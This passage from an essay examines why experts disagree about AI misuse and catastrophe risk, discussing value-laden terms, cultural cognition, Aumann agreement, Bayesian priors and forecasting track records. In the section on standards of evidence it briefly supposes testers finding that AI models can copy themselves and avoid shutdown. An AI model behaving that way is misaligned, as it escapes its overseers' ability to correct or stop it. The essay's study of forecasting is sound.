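The philosopher R. M. Hare thought people could divide "cruel" into a description, such as "causing deep suffering", and a negative attitude to whatever fits it. Putnam replies that the description doesn't match the word. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they weren't normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. To apply the word well, a person has to understand, at least in imagination,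 the ethical point of view behind it.

The word "misuse" mixes a fact with a judgement. If the police use an AI model to break into a gang's computers and the gang uses the same model to break into police computers, many people will call only the second case misuse, even if the technique is identical. "Safe" is also a mixture, because it means that a risk is low enough to accept. Two experts can agree that a model adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk of an attack but disagree about whether the model is safe. "Catastrophe" depends on which losses count and how large they have to be, and severity scales differ on both.

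Forecasters can often avoid this problem by replacing the word with a question that has a clear answer. Instead of asking about a "catastrophe", a survey on AI could ask whether an AI-assisted attack will kill at least 100,000 people before 2030. This doesn't have to cover everything "catastrophe" does, whereas Hare needed a description that matched "cruel" in every case. Choosing the question still involves a value judgement, but one that people can see and dispute. Some may well object that it doesn't measure the chance of a permanent surveillance state, which they may fear more.

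### Do people's values affect their forecasts?

Even when a question is clear, people may prefer an answer that suits their values. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call this *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. In one of their experiments, about 1,100 Americans interpreted a table of results that was described either as a test of a skin cream or as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream version, but they did much worse on the gun version when the correct answer went against their political side. The two sides disagreed most about guns among the people with the best numerical skills. Skill with data may help people defend what they already believe.

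Later work gives less support to the idea that one political side is especially closed-minded. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists with rival views on this question. The rivals listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and agreed on only one, how little people change their beliefs when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with more extreme views were also slightly more rigid.

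These results are consistent with Kahan's. If both sides resist unwelcome evidence equally, a person's politics won't predict how rigid they are, even though everyone is biased.

Both groups of researchers studied the public, but experts answering questions in their own field may behave differently. In a survey of economists, Fuchs and colleagues found only a weak correlation between values and factual estimates. I don't know of a comparable study of experts on AI misuse.

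Views about policy can also influence forecasts. Suppose an expert would support a ban on open models if it reduced the risk of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the evidence they know points to 0.3. If they dislike the ban for other reasons, they may persuade themselves that the figure is 0.1. They may also report 0.1 without believing it, to influence the government. In both cases the disagreement with supporters of the ban would look factual, but better evidence might not change the expert's position.

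Researchers could test whether views about policy affect forecasts by randomly dividing experts into two groups. One group would read about a cheap remedy, such as screening DNA orders, and the other about a ban on publishing model weights. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an attack if governments did nothing. Since the remedy they read about has no bearing on that question, a clear difference between the groups' estimates would be evidence of such an effect.

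### When honest experts share the same evidence

Even experts who avoid all these problems may give different probabilities. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people must give the same probability under certain conditions, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The people must be perfectly rational and start from identical *priors*, the probabilities they give before seeing the evidence. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

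Two experts who start from the same prior and reason equally well can reach agreement without sharing their evidence. If A estimates 20% and B estimates 1%, each can infer that the other has seen something they haven't. Both should then adjust, and keep adjusting as they learn each other's new estimates, until they agree.

AI experts don't fully meet any of these conditions. Participants in FRI's 2023 project could compare forecasts, but Gus had less reason to follow researchers who seemed to think very differently. Another sceptic expected their forecast to rise, which a perfectly rational forecaster would never do. Experts on biological weapons face a further obstacle, because their reasons may be dangerous to share. Better discussion can reduce most of these problems, but it may not remove a difference in priors. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors especially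 problematic.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why priors matter so much. It is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4). A person multiplies their prior odds that a claim is true by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one person starts from slow historical change, as FRI's sceptics tended to, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Another starts from the fate of other species, as the worried participants did, and puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence that they agree is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

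| | Starts from slow historical change | Starts from the fate of other species |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% (1 to 999) | 20% (1 to 4) |
| After one piece of evidence | 0.5% (5 to 999) | 56% (5 to 4) |
| After five independent pieces | 76% (3,125 to 999) | 99.9% (3,125 to 4) |

They agree completely about what the first piece of evidence means, yet the gap between them grows from 20 to 55 percentage points. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, but there may not be five clear warnings before a catastrophe.

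### A third kind of crux

People can also differ in their standards of evidence, meaning how far a given result should move them. In FRI's project, Blake and Yael, the median pair, both said how their forecasts would change if testers found that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Their answers imply a Bayes factor of about 1.1 for Blake and 1.5 for Yael, so Yael considers the finding stronger evidence. But Yael's odds before the finding were about 150 times Blake's. If Blake had used Yael's Bayes factor, Blake's forecast would have risen only from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Most of their disagreement came from their starting forecasts, which weren't pure priors because they already reflected evidence from before the project.

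Disagreements about priors and standards of evidence are a third kind of crux. They affect factual conclusions, but no single observation can settle them, because each person interprets it using their own prior and standards. They aren't value cruxes either, because they aren't about what matters or what risk is acceptable.

Jeffrey noted in a footnote that in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, logic determines how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis only after someone has chosen a formula, and Carnap regarded that choice as a practical decision. Putnam makes a related point about the preference for simple and coherent theories. He calls simplicity and coherence values too, though they concern how to describe the world correctly rather than how to live. Scientists can't check whether such standards lead to the truth without relying on them.

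A prior is partly a summary of older evidence, so the disagreement is partly factual. That is a good reason to ask people what their priors are based on. A person who expects slow change may point to economic history, which others can check. But the two sides can agree about economic history and about extinct species, and still disagree about which is the better guide to AI. They can argue about the similarities, but they can't run an experiment to find out which comparison is right.

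In a dispute about misuse, one expert might start from the rarity of biological attacks and another from how quickly AI has mastered skills that specialists thought were years away. Both are using real evidence, but a survey that collects only final probabilities won't show how much weight each expert gives that evidence.

### Can track records settle it?

If one starting point usually leads to better forecasts, that is a reason to trust it, but the record so far is mixed. In FRI's 2022 tournament, expecting slow change led to worse forecasts about AI but better ones about climate technology, and short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk.

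Forecasts of rare disasters take too long to test directly. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.005% and another at 1%, the ends of the middle half of answers in Parry and colleagues' first survey. A year without an outbreak is only about 1.01 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second (99.995% divided by 99%), so it would take about 230 such years for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by a factor of ten. A single outbreak would favour the higher forecast by a factor of 200, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the outbreak.

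Researchers can get results sooner by scoring predictions of related events, such as laboratory trials, failed attacks and smaller incidents. Those scores are useful for the steps they cover, but someone who predicts a trial well probably understands novices' skills and may know no more than anyone else about how many people want to start an epidemic. The people who best predicted the results of Active Site's trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

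### What a partial separation needs

Separating facts from values can be useful even if the separation is incomplete. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that scientists should minimise, rather than try to exclude, the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, similarly defines the value-free ideal as something to follow "as much as possible". According to the interviews in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, climate scientists who have written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also treat value-free science as an ideal, although their sense of moral responsibility and their wish to be useful to governments can conflict with it.

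Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers can state social values as separate premises without endorsing them, and work out several sets of policies for people with different goals. Experts on misuse could treat definitions and priors the same way, by publishing their forecasts under each reasonable alternative.

Suppose experts estimate that a restriction would reduce the annual risk of an attack by 0.4 percentage points if they start from the rarity of past attacks, and by 1.5 points if they start from the speed of AI progress. Anyone who would accept the restriction for a reduction smaller than 0.4 points can support it under either estimate, and anyone who would require more than 1.5 points can oppose it under either. Only people whose minimum falls in between need to decide which starting point to trust.
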